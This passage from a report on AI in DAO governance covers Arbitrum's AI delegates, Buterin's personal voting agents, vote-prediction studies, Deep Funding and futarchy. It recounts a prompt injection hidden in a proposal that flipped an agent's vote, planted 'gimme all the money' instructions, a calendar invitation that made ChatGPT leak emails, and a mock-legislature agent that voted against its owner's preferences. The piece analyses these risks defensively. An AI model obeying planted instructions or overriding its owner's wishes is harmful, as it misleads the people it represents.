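Several delegates had warned against giving one team so many votes. x23.ai, which made the point most clearly, had an interest in saying so because it was a rival building its own AI tools for DAOs, but its argument was sound. If one supplier holds most of the votes set aside for AI, other suppliers have less to work with, and the DAO can't compare their agents. Event Horizon answered that one product often leads its field without capturing a DAO, citing Tally, the website where many DAOs voted.

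x23.ai recommended the approach of Optimism, another network built on Ethereum. Optimism's foundation had invited teams to develop AI delegates and chosen several of them, including x23.ai. Arbitrum could do the same, x23.ai suggested, by giving each supplier some ARB and judging its agents as it would judge human delegates, by their participation, their contributions and how well they served the network's aims. Smaller loans to several suppliers would also limit the damage if one set of agents shared a bias.

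It is still unclear how Optimism's AI delegates compared with one another. x23.ai closed on 21 September 2025, saying that it wanted to move to products with healthier finances. The software company Bleu used a separate Optimism grant to build an AI adviser, GovGPT, which was still available in 2026. Bleu has income from other clients, so GovGPT did not have to support the company on its own.

Other suppliers also ran out of money or customers. Tally closed in March 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed friendlier US cryptocurrency regulation for giving DAOs less reason to pay for careful governance. Polkassembly, the main voting website for the Polkadot network, stopped active work after members voted down its funding.

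Tally therefore turned out to be a bad example for Event Horizon to choose. It caused trouble for its users without capturing a DAO, because they had to find another service when it closed. The closure of a company that supplies AI voters can do more harm, because the company may hold the chats in which users told their agents what they wanted, as Event Horizon did. If it deletes those chats, nobody can later check whether the agents voted as their users had asked.

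## Personal AI agents that vote for their owners: Buterin's proposal and NEAR's plan

Event Horizon ran every agent in its pool and could read what users told them. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that each member of a DAO should instead have a personal agent that votes in secret. NEAR, another blockchain, has a similar plan for its governance body, House of Stake. Both systems are still largely unbuilt, so the best evidence comes from tests of how well models predict people's votes.

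### What Buterin proposed

Buterin argues that a DAO makes thousands of decisions in many fields, and that most members lack the time and knowledge to judge them. As Rodrigues reported in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (2026), Buterin wants each member to have a language model that learns their views from past messages and stated values, then votes for them. When the agent can't tell how its owner would vote on something important, it would explain the background and ask.

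Suppose a member has often argued on the forum that the treasury should avoid risky investments. Her agent could vote against buying a volatile token without asking her. If someone proposed a merger with another DAO, a subject she has never mentioned, the agent would send her a summary and wait for her answer.

Buterin prefers personal AI agents to ordinary delegation because people have little influence after they delegate their votes, according to Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines How AI Could Strengthen Decentralized Governance* (2026). In most DAOs they can still move their votes to someone else, but they have to watch their delegate to know when to do so. Many evidently don't, since House of Stake found that some of its delegates had built up substantial voting power while abstaining or hardly voting.

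In the same post, Buterin called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, as Traders Union reported in *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. A month earlier he had named privacy and decision fatigue as the two main obstacles for DAOs. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) quotes him as saying that members who must decide something every week take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest. He proposes personal agents to reduce the fatigue and cryptography to provide privacy.

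Some decisions also depend on information that a DAO can't publish, such as job applications or the details of a legal dispute. Buterin suggests that each member's agent examine this material inside a sealed computation that releases only the agent's verdict. One way is to use a TEE, which requires trust in the hardware. Another is to use a garbled circuit, a form of multi-party computation in which one party encrypts a calculation step by step and another carries it out without seeing the data. Garbled circuits don't require trust in a chip, but they are far slower than running a model normally.

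The seal would make an agent's mistakes harder to detect. A member would learn that her agent had voted against a job applicant but not why, since the reasons could reveal what was in the file. If the agent had confused two applicants, she could not tell from the vote alone.

### Voting in secret

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a voter is entitled to vote and has voted only once, without revealing who the voter is. Suppose a DAO gives one vote to each of 1,000 members who have passed an identity check. In a common design, the vote works as follows.

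1. Each member's software picks a long random number and keeps it secret. It then runs the number through a hash function, which turns it into a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly work back to the original.
2. The members register their fingerprints, and the DAO publishes the list of all 1,000.
3. When a proposal comes up, the member's agent makes a second fingerprint, this time from the secret number and the proposal's number together. It sends this to the voting contract with the vote and a proof. The proof shows that the sender knows a secret number behind one of the 1,000 registered fingerprints, and that the second fingerprint comes from the same number. It doesn't show which of the 1,000 it is.
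4. The contract checks the proof, counts the vote and stores the second fingerprint. If the member tries to vote again on this proposal, the same two numbers will produce the same fingerprint, and the contract will refuse the vote. On the next proposal the fingerprint will be different, so nobody can link the member's votes to one another.

The proof shows only that a voter is on the list, so the DAO still needs a way to stop one person from joining the list under several identities (a Sybil attack). Token voting can also reveal who cast a ballot, because the contract needs the number of tokens behind each vote. If only one holder has 2,314,000 tokens, a ballot with that weight identifies the holder. A DAO can avoid this by encrypting the ballots and publishing only the total.

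Anonymity alone does not prevent bribery, although Rodrigues lists protection from it among the benefits of such proofs. A member can sell her vote by giving the buyer her secret number, which lets the buyer recompute the second fingerprint and find her ballot. A system called MACI makes this harder. Voters send encrypted ballots to a coordinator and can secretly replace them later, so a buyer cannot tell whether the ballot he paid for still counts. The coordinator must prove that the total is correct, but can read the votes.

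Secrecy also makes an agent's mistakes harder to investigate. A member whose agent voted the wrong way can use her secret number to find the ballot, but she can't prove the mistake without giving up her anonymity. Under MACI she may be unable to prove it at all, because anything that would convince an investigator would also convince a vote buyer. Other members would also be unable to run the checks that Arbitrum's delegates wanted, such as a breakdown of voters by the number of tokens they held.

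This matters less than it would for an ordinary delegate, who casts other people's votes and ought to answer for them in public. People casting their own votes in an election don't have to explain themselves to anyone. A personal agent answers to its owner, who could keep a private log of its votes and reasons. The design does well on correction, since the owner can retrain or dismiss the agent before the next vote, but it deliberately gives up public attribution, and explanation depends on the log. As reported, it leaves open who would judge a complaint or pay for a loss.

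### What House of Stake plans and what it runs

House of Stake already runs votes. Holders of NEAR's token lock it up to get voting power, a committee screens proposals, and holders vote directly or through delegates, according to NEAR's *About the House of Stake category*. An earlier attempt at community governance on NEAR suffered from low turnout and badly designed incentives.

House of Stake's blog describes a plan to introduce AI gradually. In the second planned phase, House of Stake takes on more responsibility for the network, beginning with its economics. In the third phase, AI becomes a "first-class participant", starting by supporting decisions and managing work. Later, in what the blog calls swarm governance, agents could represent the preferences of thousands of stakeholders at once. This could mean thousands of personal agents, as Buterin proposes, or a few agents that each represent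 many people, which would be closer to Event Horizon's pool.

Research for this has begun. House of Stake announced a partnership with Stanford OpenLab to study AI delegation, private and verifiable AI systems, and human oversight, and said it would put any prototypes to the community. But its programme for April to December 2026 does not mention AI. It focuses on the treasury, economic policy and testing a faster process for proposals, which can currently take more than 30 days from submission to execution.

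That programme also paused House of Stake's scheme for endorsed delegates, whom the screening committee had chosen through a competition. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens. Only 139 of them had delegated to another address, and 56 had chosen an endorsed delegate. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence.

These holders are unusually committed, so the figures are weak evidence about everyone else. But they might prefer a personal agent to a delegate, because an agent is meant to save time without handing the vote to another person. They also locked more tokens when there were proposals to vote on, which suggests that some people pay attention when there is something to decide.

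### How well models predict votes

Capponi and colleagues ran the largest test on DAO votes, using 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum and Uniswap. Their agent, built on gpt-4o-mini, read each proposal along with the forum discussion, the course of the voting and market data. It then picked the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result in 92.5 per cent of cases. Human voters who had voted at least five times were on the winning side 76.6 per cent of the time on average.

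The agent's score looks less impressive next to always voting yes, because DAOs approve most of what reaches a vote. Capponi and colleagues don't report how that rule would have done. In the larger sample behind *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), approval won about 88 per cent of the votes that ended in either approval or rejection. The agent's score on proposals with two options works out at about 94 per cent. The samples differ, so the gap could be larger or smaller than six points, but always voting yes would clearly have beaten the average human voter too.

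The agent matched the result on 99.1 per cent of two-option proposals to change the protocol, but on only 63.7 per cent of the others. A tendency to approve changes could explain much of this difference. On 118 two-option proposals where no more than 60 per cent of the voting power had backed the winner, the agent matched 58.1 per cent of results, compared with about 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

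It still scored 91.7 per cent without the running tallies, so it was not simply copying the side in the lead. But it didn't show better judgement than the voters. Token prices rose after roughly half of the decisions it endorsed on two-option proposals, much as they did after the DAOs' own decisions.

A personal agent has to predict how its individual owner would vote. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested two models on almost 11,000 Americans who had told survey researchers how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, the models predicted whether that person had voted for the Democrat or the Republican, and were right nearly 85 per cent of the time.

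*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, describes a Stanford class in which shareholder votes proved much harder to predict. Thirty students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their answers would later be used to test AI agents. Each student then trained an agent by talking to it about their views. On average, the agents matched their owners' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

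Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap between 85 and 62 per cent. An American's ideology predicts their vote for president fairly well, but not their views on a company's reporting rules. Most DAO proposals are more like reporting rules than presidential elections. The students also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and larger or newer models may do better.

How the students trained their agents also seemed to matter. Two agents got all ten votes right. One belonged to a student who had noticed it kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask the ten questions it expected her to find hardest. The other belonged to a student who had asked it to argue with his answers. Two students are too few to prove that either method works, but both methods made the agent seek information it lacked about its owner.

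A second exercise put the agents in a mock legislature, where they could trade votes for tokens and their owners could not intervene. One agent voted against every one of its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, and she thought she might have taught it what she believed but not how strongly.

More data about a person should make for a better agent, but people leave behind very different amounts of text and video, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out. In a DAO, someone who posts on the forum every day would probably get a more faithful agent than someone who has never posted, even though the quiet members have the most to gain from an agent.

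### When every agent makes the same mistake

An agent as accurate as the models in the election study would still get 15 votes in 100 wrong. As with Event Horizon's agents, these mistakes do far more harm if many agents make the same ones.

If 550 of 1,000 voters support a proposal, 450 oppose it, and each voter's agent has an independent 15 per cent chance of error, about 82 supporters' votes will go to the opposition and about 68 opponents' votes will go the other way. The expected result is therefore 535 to 465, with a standard deviation of about 11 votes. Supporters would have to lose another 35 votes to lose their majority, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time.

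Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one model, which misunderstands 15 per cent of proposals so badly that every agent votes the wrong way. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the majority loses by 450 to 550 on those proposals. That is 15 per cent of the time, about 150 times as often as before.

Using several models would make a reversed result less likely. If three models each served a third of the voters and failed independently, two would have to fail on the same proposal to reverse the result, which would happen about 6 per cent of the time. With five models, it would happen just under 3 per cent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may misread the same proposals.

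Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes, but there is good evidence that they would share some errors. The models that Qi and colleagues tested were accurate overall but misjudged some demographic groups' share of the vote by 10 points or more. Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer did not fix this, because the model repeated the same mistakes. Telling a model to be fair could double the error for a group.

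*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports a similar tilt in voting advice for Germans. For just under 70 per cent of voters, a language model recommended the same party as a method based on experts' ratings of party positions. The model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than that method did, and hardly ever recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The experts' ratings can be disputed too, but a tilt of this kind doesn't shrink as more people take the advice.

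Someone could also cause a shared error deliberately. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes an agent that voted as he would have on a difficult shareholder proposal, but changed its vote after he hid a message in the proposal's text. In a DAO, this kind of attack, called prompt injection, could reach every member's agent through the same proposal. Hall imagines a future in which three systems cast 80 per cent of shareholder votes and campaigners write their proposals to suit those systems. Buterin's safeguard, that an agent asks its owner when unsure, might not help, because a deceived agent may not realise it needs to ask.

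Secret ballots would hide how exposed a DAO was to this danger, unless each ballot also carried a proof of which model had cast it. The DAO could then publish the number of votes from each model without naming any owner, and members could see whether they were relying too heavily on one model.

### Giving the vote back to people

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* argues that people should instead cast their own votes in secret, with AI systems able to read the record but never vote. It objects that values don't settle a decision by themselves. Someone has to work out what they imply, and under Buterin's plan the agent would do that.

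The Stanford class ran into this problem. Students often didn't know what they thought about an issue. Sometimes Claude put into words a principle that a student recognised at once, but at other times it felt as if Claude was doing the thinking. An owner who accepts an agent's guess may adopt it as an opinion, and the agent will then score well on any test of whether it agrees with its owner.

The reply is that people have too little attention to vote on everything, and BeTrueCore's own design illustrates the difficulty. Participants would make seven decisions a day, which would take up to two hours by its estimate, and few DAO members would do that. The design also has no working version and draws on disputed claims that random-number generators respond to world events. The objection doesn't depend on BeTrueCore's design, but anyone who raises it has to explain what should happen to the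 votes of people who won't take part.

At present those votes go unused or to a delegate, so an agent only has to improve on that. Its accuracy greatly affects how much influence its owner gains. If 100 people agree on a proposal and their agents vote as they would 85 per cent of the time, the 15 wrong votes cancel 15 right ones, and the group moves the result by 70 votes. At the Stanford class's 62 per cent, it would move the result by only 24. That is still more influence than if nobody in the group had voted, provided that the errors were independent.

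The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* also objects that people get no further say in how a digital copy of them represents them. This is a fair criticism of a copy built once from a survey, but a developer can give the owner a say. In *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, a post on Arbitrum's forum, Kirill described an agent that votes only on proposals it classes as simple and low-risk. It tells its owner how it will vote and why, then waits a day before voting so the owner can cancel.

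Kirill's delay works like a timelock for a single vote and, like one, protects only people who read the notice. An agent could instead abstain unless its owner confirmed the vote. That would stop forgotten agents from deciding anything, but it would probably also remove most of the extra turnout.

Hall concluded that AI should be one adviser among many, and that he would not soon let his agent vote unsupervised again. A workable compromise might be to let agents vote alone on small, reversible matters and only advise on the rest. But a DAO with secret ballots could not enforce this, because it could not tell whether a person or an agent had cast a vote. The limit would have to be a setting in each owner's software, which an owner tired of being asked to decide could switch off.

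## AI models propose and human jurors check: Deep Funding

A year before he proposed personal voting agents, Buterin suggested a different way to use AI in shared decisions. A human jury would carefully judge a small sample of cases, and competing AI models would extend its judgement to the rest. The main trial of this idea is Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. According to Gitcoin, an organisation that funds such software, Buterin provided the first $250,000. Of this, $170,000 was for the projects, $40,000 for the model that best matched the jury and $40,000 for the best open-source entries.

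### The argument against a single governing AI

Buterin's essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025) begins with the simplest design, in which a group writes its members' wishes into the instructions of one AI model and gives the model control of its treasury. Buterin expects many groups to do this and thinks it will often be good enough. He objects to using it for institutions that are meant to last, because people who disagree with one another must be able to trust them.

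He has four tests for such institutions. Their rules should not favour particular people or outcomes, anyone should be able to read the rules and check the results, the rules should be simple, and they should rarely change. In his view a language model fails all four. Training biases it towards some people and outcomes, and publishing the billions of numbers inside it doesn't reveal those biases. A better model is also released every few months, and whoever chooses the replacement has the real power, whatever instructions the members wrote.

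Buterin would rather have a simple public rule and let AI systems compete under it. He compares this to a market, where property law is fairly simple and the cleverness comes from the businesses. The organisers don't need to know how a competitor works, because only its answers count. A jury answers a few of the questions, perhaps 100 out of a million, while competitors answer all of them, and those whose answers best match the jury's earn the most. Buterin calls this distilled human judgement. The method depends on competitors not knowing which questions the jury will answer, so they have to try on every one.

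In September 2025 he gave a more practical reason to avoid a single AI. In a post covered by CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, he warned that if an AI hands out money, applicants will plant instructions such as "gimme all the money" wherever it might read them. He was responding to a demonstration in which a calendar invitation made ChatGPT leak its user's emails. He again recommended a market of models, in which anyone could ask a human jury to check a result.

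Such a market gives some protection against applicants who fool a model, because that model scores badly if the jury happens to check the applicant. As with personal voting agents, the protection is weaker if most competitors rely on the same few language models.

Single-AI schemes still have supporters. One entry in the 2026 contest, posted in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, is an app that asks an AI what share of the world's economic output each user is worth and divides donations in proportion. Its defences against instructions planted for the AI include letting people vote to ban offenders.

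### Passing credit along a graph

Deep Funding starts from a graph that maps which projects depend on which others. Each link carries a weight, the share of one project's credit that belongs to another. Each main project also has an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta suggest in *Deep Funding* that the Brave browser might keep only 0.2 because it is built on Chromium, while the programming language Solidity might keep 0.8.

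Buterin's essay illustrates this with invented weights for the ideas behind Ethereum. The cypherpunk movement, which championed cryptography as a defence of privacy, gets 0.205 of the credit. It passes 0.6 of that to its own influences, and one older tradition receives 0.173 of what it passes on. The same tradition also influenced a second idea, which gets 0.195 of the credit, passes on 0.648 of it and owes the tradition 0.201 of that. The tradition's total share comes from multiplying the weights along each path and adding the two results:

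0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.0213 + 0.0254 ≈ 0.047

The tradition would receive $4.67 of a $100 donation (the essay prints $4.66). Errors in the weights also multiply along a path, so if all three weights are 1.5 times too high, the payment will be about 3.4 times too high.

Jurors don't set these weights directly. They see two projects, choose the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. If a juror says that project B is worth *m* times as much as project A, a submission that gives them weights *w*_A and *w*_B has an error of

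(ln *w*_B − ln *w*_A − ln *m*)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. Using logarithms means that a ratio twice too high costs as much as one twice too low. The submission's score is its average error over all the comparisons, and lower is better.

Suppose a juror says B is worth four times as much as A, and a submission gives A 0.02 and B 0.05, a ratio of 2.5. The difference between ln 4 (1.386) and ln 2.5 (0.916) is 0.470, and squaring it gives an error of 0.221. A second submission that values B at eight times A is too high by 0.693 on the same log scale, so its error is 0.480.

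Buterin's design rewards the best mix of submissions rather than the best single one. Here, averaging the two submissions' logarithms with about 60 per cent of the weight on the first matches the juror exactly, so the first would earn about 60 per cent of the prize and the second about 40 per cent. The second is worse but still earns a share because it corrects the first, whereas a copy of the first would not improve the mix.

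The 2025 trial was simpler. Anyone can donate to 45 projects at once through Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* page, which uses only the winning model's weights.

### How far the jurors agreed

The first round covered about 30 main projects and some 5,000 dependencies. Deep Funding's *SCALING HIGH QUALITY HUMAN JUDGEMENT* set a goal of 15,000 weights for the whole graph. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors cast 611 votes, 402 comparing main projects and 209 comparing dependencies.

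Exactly two jurors voted on 28 of the pairs of dependencies, and they chose the same winner 89 per cent of the time. Exactly two also voted on 60 pairs of main projects, but they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement on main projects could be anywhere from about 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin, to about 75 per cent. Dependencies were probably easier to compare because they range from vital cryptographic code to minor conveniences, whereas all the main projects matter. Haste doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since jurors who thought for longer about two main projects rarely reached a very different verdict.

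Jurors also exaggerated. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who built a later version of the jury's website, reports that the median juror called one project five times as valuable as the other. The weights that best reconciled all the answers had a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, another programming tool. Combined with the other answers, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money. The website never showed jurors how their answers would affect the result, so nobody knows whether the juror intended this.

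Squaring the errors gives such answers a lot of influence. A submission that rated Solidity twice as valuable as Remix would have a squared error of 38.6 on that comparison, 175 times the 0.221 in the example above. Yeung and colleagues later chose Huber loss for their prediction market, which squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. If the switch comes at an error of 1, the extreme answer still counts about 52 times as much as the ordinary one, down from 175.

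A contestant's calculation shows how much the jurors contradicted one another. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, searched for the 45 weights that best fitted 374 of the jurors' comparisons. The average squared error was still 4.22, equivalent to missing by a factor of about eight. Extreme answers probably account for much of this, but no other set of weights would have fitted the same comparisons better. (The judges noticed that duemelin had left a chatbot's introduction in the post, though the method is a standard one.)

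### Too little data

The original rules in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* offered $30,000 in prizes and set aside another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design. The Ethereum Foundation then paid $25,000 for a contest on 45 projects, according to *Gitcoin OSS Domain*.

With so few comparisons to learn from, complicated models often overfitted, meaning they fitted the jurors' quirks too closely. A contestant called kwachunling, writing in the same thread as duemelin, described a neural network that reached the top ten on the provisional ranking but scored no points on the final, hidden comparisons. A team from Bhutan entered with five hours left and briefly took first place with a simple calculation, which it readily admitted was fitted to answers already made public.

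The Bhutanese team also found that the organisers had divided the jurors' answers unevenly. The organisers had promised in the rules to split each juror's comparisons equally between training, public tests and private tests. But one juror had eight comparisons in the training data and two in the tests, while another's were split about evenly. The team didn't allege cheating, but it said a supposedly neutral contest should leave no room to suspect it.

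Buterin's idea could still work despite these problems, because choosing among 30 entries takes less information than working out 45 weights. One of the judges was impressed that David Gasquez had ranked very high without using any training data. His entry used a committee of language models to imitate jurors, so the jury only had to recognise a good model.

Scoring also catches entries that merely look good. One submission in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes a "production-grade" system at length, but it generated its predictions by scrambling each project's name, a method its author presented as a placeholder. A committee reading the description might miss that, but comparing the predictions with the jury's answers should expose the problem. A few hundred noisy answers cannot reliably tell two good models apart, even though the choice between them can change a project's payment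 considerably.

### From a contest to a market

Yeung and colleagues proposed replacing the contest with a prediction market. Traders would buy tokens whose eventual value depends on how a jury rates each project, and the tokens' prices would set each project's share of the funding. Traders would be forecasting a jury's opinion, whereas in futarchy they forecast the effects of a decision.

The contest had rewarded people for entering several models in the hope that one would do well, which is a kind of Sybil attack. In a market each bet costs money, so traders gain nothing by splitting a bet among several identities. They can also stick to projects they know, while contestants had to rate every project.

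Yeung and colleagues also argue that a market can be more accurate than its jury. If traders don't know who the jurors will be, they can't predict individual jurors' biases, so their best guess is the project's true value. The argument works for mistakes that vary from juror to juror. But if traders know that jurors tend to favour famous projects, they can profit by betting on that bias, and the price will include it.

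*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a trial on the same 45 projects in which traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made small losses. The organisers put in about $44,000 so that people could trade, and got about $38,000 back.

The organisers then used the market for part of GG24, a Gitcoin funding round, to divide $350,000 among 98 code repositories and their dependencies. They carried over 44 repositories without checks and had the trial's winning model pick 80 of 201 others. They kept 53 of those 80, removing any that were inactive or called apps in their own descriptions, and added Deep Funding's own repository to help fund the mechanism. The model also set the market's opening prices.

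At the time of that update, Foundry, a developers' tool, led with 3.3 per cent, followed by go-ethereum, the software that many Ethereum computers run, with 3.1 per cent. These shares would be worth about $11,600 and $10,900, including the part due to dependencies. The allocations were not final, because the organisers planned to settle the market and fix the payments only after the next round, GG25.

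Traders had traded only $1,500, although $350,000 was to be divided. If hardly anyone trades, the final prices will mostly be the opening ones, and a single AI model will have set the allocation after all.

A thin market is also easier to manipulate. Suppose a project is due $35,000 and its true originality is 0.8, so it should keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000. It could buy tokens in its own originality until the price reached $1, and keep the full $35,000. If jurors later scored it at 0.8, it would lose up to 20 cents on each token it had bought for more than 80 cents. So it would come out ahead if it had to buy fewer than 35,000 tokens.

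One of the judges of the 2025 contest had raised this danger. The organisers reply that manipulation attracts traders who profit by betting against it, which is true if enough of them are watching. A better safeguard, which Yeung and colleagues allow for, is to replace the market price with a jury's score, so that the project would lose money on its tokens and gain nothing.

### Who chooses the jurors

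The first jurors were invited. For GG24, the organisers let anyone with an ENS name take part, but a three-person "meta jury" decides which judgements have good enough reasons to count. Its members are Devansh Mehta, who helps run the round, and Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson of the Dev Tools Guild, some of whose projects are competing for the money. Any two of them can add a new member.

The filter keeps people from filling the jury with friends, but whoever controls it can influence every result by rejecting inconvenient judgements. The organisers acknowledge that the meta jury "holds significant power", call it a stopgap and have asked for better designs. They also propose to report the share of judgements the meta jury accepts, which would help outsiders more if the rejected ones were published too.

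Finding jurors has been at least as hard as choosing them. Only about 20 people completed the full set of questions on the new website, Verdict, in three months, even though Buterin shared its announcement. Most of the useful answers came from personal requests, and nearly all the answers about dependencies came from Mehta sitting down with developers. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation and recommended that each of the 98 repositories supply a juror before receiving money. This could produce almost five times as many jurors, and well-informed ones, but each would have a stake in the outcome.

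Verdict also departs from the random sampling that Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* presents as part of the mechanism. Jurors first picked the three repositories they thought most valuable, then received seven random ones that they could swap. Niemerg sensibly wanted more data on the projects due the most money, but traders can now guess which repositories jurors will check and neglect the rest.

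### AI help for the jurors

Few people know 98 repositories well, so Verdict gives jurors an AI-written summary of each one. Verdict also suggests which of two repositories is more valuable, by how much and why. Jurors liked the summaries more than any other feature.

The summaries and suggestions both draw on weights by Gasquez, who had also built the trial's winning model. The language model that wrote the summaries was given each repository's rank under those weights. Niemerg told the model that made the suggestions to depart from the weights less than 10 per cent of the time. Gasquez's work thus influenced the entrants, the opening prices and the jurors who were supposed to check those prices. A juror who usually accepts the suggestion adds little independent judgement and may confirm a mistake in the weights rather than catch it.

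The AI summaries given to jurors also bring back the danger that Buterin warned about. They draw partly on each repository's README, an introductory file written by its own developers. A developer could plant instructions for the AI there and influence the jury through the summary. There is no sign that anyone did.

Niemerg answers that the suggestions give jurors one informed view to accept or dispute. He invited other model builders to supply other views, but none had done so. When he had AI imitate the jurors, it tended to pick whichever project came first and call it five times as valuable. His experience supports keeping people on the jury, but it doesn't show how much the suggestions sway them. He could measure that by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors.

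The help was more necessary for dependencies, because developers had previously faced long lists that mixed essential code with trivial tools. One AI system cut 13,099 links to 5,314, and another estimated the weights. Developers then saw a completed list and typically corrected four to seven entries.

Contestants soon noticed that the list was valuable. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reasoned that most jurors would change only a few numbers, and so relied mainly on the AI's weights to predict the jurors' weights. This undermines the argument that the market will cancel out jurors' biases, because everyone can see the starting point that biases the jurors.

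The developers did change the AI's list, however. Anas put the total error of the AI's unedited weights at 1.037 across three projects with published answers. This suggests that developers moved, on average, about 17 per cent of each project's credit between dependencies. That is a substantial correction, although their weights might have differed more from the AI's if they had started without its list.

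The organisers published those answers before the contest closed, which caused a problem because the public ranking depended on them. One contestant, James, who had led for several days, complained that anyone could now get a perfect score. Another, Ash, cut his error on the public ranking from 0.36 to 0.075, partly by writing prompts that told a language model roughly what some of the weights should be. Ash expected the final ranking to use other answers that were still private, which would limit the damage.

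### Challenging a result

Under the design by Yeung and colleagues, a project that thinks its share is too low can bet against the price or pay for a jury to evaluate the weight. They expect few projects to pay, because the possibility of a jury evaluation should be enough to discourage manipulation. But both options cost money, and small, overlooked projects are likely to have the least. Refunding the fee when the jury agrees with the project would make this much fairer.

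Neither option helps a project that the model kept out of the round. It rejected 121 of the 201 candidates, and its ranking came with no reasons the rejected projects could dispute. Grow the Pie, an analytics service, was excluded because it keeps its code in three repositories, none of which ranked high enough alone. The organisers acknowledge this flaw and have suggested grouping related repositories. For future rounds, they are considering a bond that applicants would lose if the market valued them too low. This would give rejected projects a way to enter, but would again favour those with money.

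Deep Funding does fairly well on attribution, since the people running it are known, and on explaining the jury's decisions, since jurors give reasons that the organisers promise to publish. It also provides a body to judge the models, but that body is not independent of the organisers. Mistakes can be corrected mainly before the money is paid out, and the design offers no compensation to a project that was wrongly underpaid.

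The design has also changed with almost every trial. Karma, a service that tracks grants, describes an earlier contest based on funding data from 2019 to 2024. Later trials used jurors' comparisons, then a market, and then a model to choose entrants together with a market to pay them. Experiments have to change, but Buterin's fourth test was that a neutral institution's rules should rarely change. For now, the people who redesign Deep Funding between rounds have much the same power as the people who would choose the next model in the system he rejected.

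## Decisions by prediction market: MetaDAO and Optimism's futarchy trial

In futarchy, traders bet on what will happen if an organisation adopts a measure, and the resulting market prices determine whether it does. The economist Robin Hanson devised futarchy with national governments in mind. No government has adopted it, so most of the practical evidence comes from DAOs.

### Two prices for one decision

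Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because they fail to use what some people already know. He argues that betting markets use this knowledge better, since anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. He cites a comparison in which markets beat national opinion polls at predicting US presidential elections 451 times out of 596. Under his proposal, voters' representatives would define a measure of national welfare similar to GDP, and a policy would become law when market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure.

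A DAO can use the price of its own token as the goal. In an invented example, a member proposes spending treasury money on a mobile app, and two markets in the token open for a few days. Trades in the pass market take effect only if the proposal passes, and trades in the fail market only if it fails. If the average price is $10.60 in the pass market and $10.10 in the fail market, traders expect the token to be worth about 5 per cent more with the app, so the proposal passes.

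The two prices can differ because each market cancels its trades if its condition isn't met. At MetaDAO, a DAO on the Solana blockchain, the software does this by turning every deposit into two kinds of conditional tokens. A trader who deposits $1,060 gets 1,060 pass-dollars and 1,060 fail-dollars. If she expects the app to succeed, she can spend her pass-dollars on 100 pass-tokens at $10.60 each and keep her fail-dollars.

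If the proposal passes, her pass-tokens become 100 real tokens and her fail-dollars become worthless. She has paid $1,060 for the tokens, so she gains $140 if they rise to $12 and loses $160 if they fall to $9. If the proposal fails, her pass-tokens become worthless, but her fail-dollars become $1,060 in real money, so she neither gains nor loses. When she decides what to pay in the pass market, she therefore only has to consider what happens if the proposal passes.

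### MetaDAO's record

According to Alea Research, MetaDAO makes its own decisions this way and offers the same markets to other projects, including the trading service Drift. Anyone can trade, including people who own none of the project's governance tokens. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives a simplified example in which a proposal has a pass threshold of 3 per cent, which keeps small random price differences from changing the outcome.

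By late 2024, MetaDAO had carried out 15 proposals. Its markets have considered questions ranging from whether to build a new product to whether to destroy 99 per cent of the treasury, according to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*. A proposal to build Futard.io, a website for launching joke cryptocurrencies, drew record trading.

It is hard to tell whether any of these decisions was a mistake. The token's price may fall after a proposal passes, but nobody can observe what the price would have been if the proposal had failed.

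The most contentious decision was on the sixth proposal, in which Ben Hawkins asked to buy $50,000 worth of tokens from the treasury below the market price. Prophet, who works on MetaDAO, said in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to sway the markets, much of it buying in the pass market to make the proposal look valuable. Other traders bet against Hawkins, and the proposal failed.

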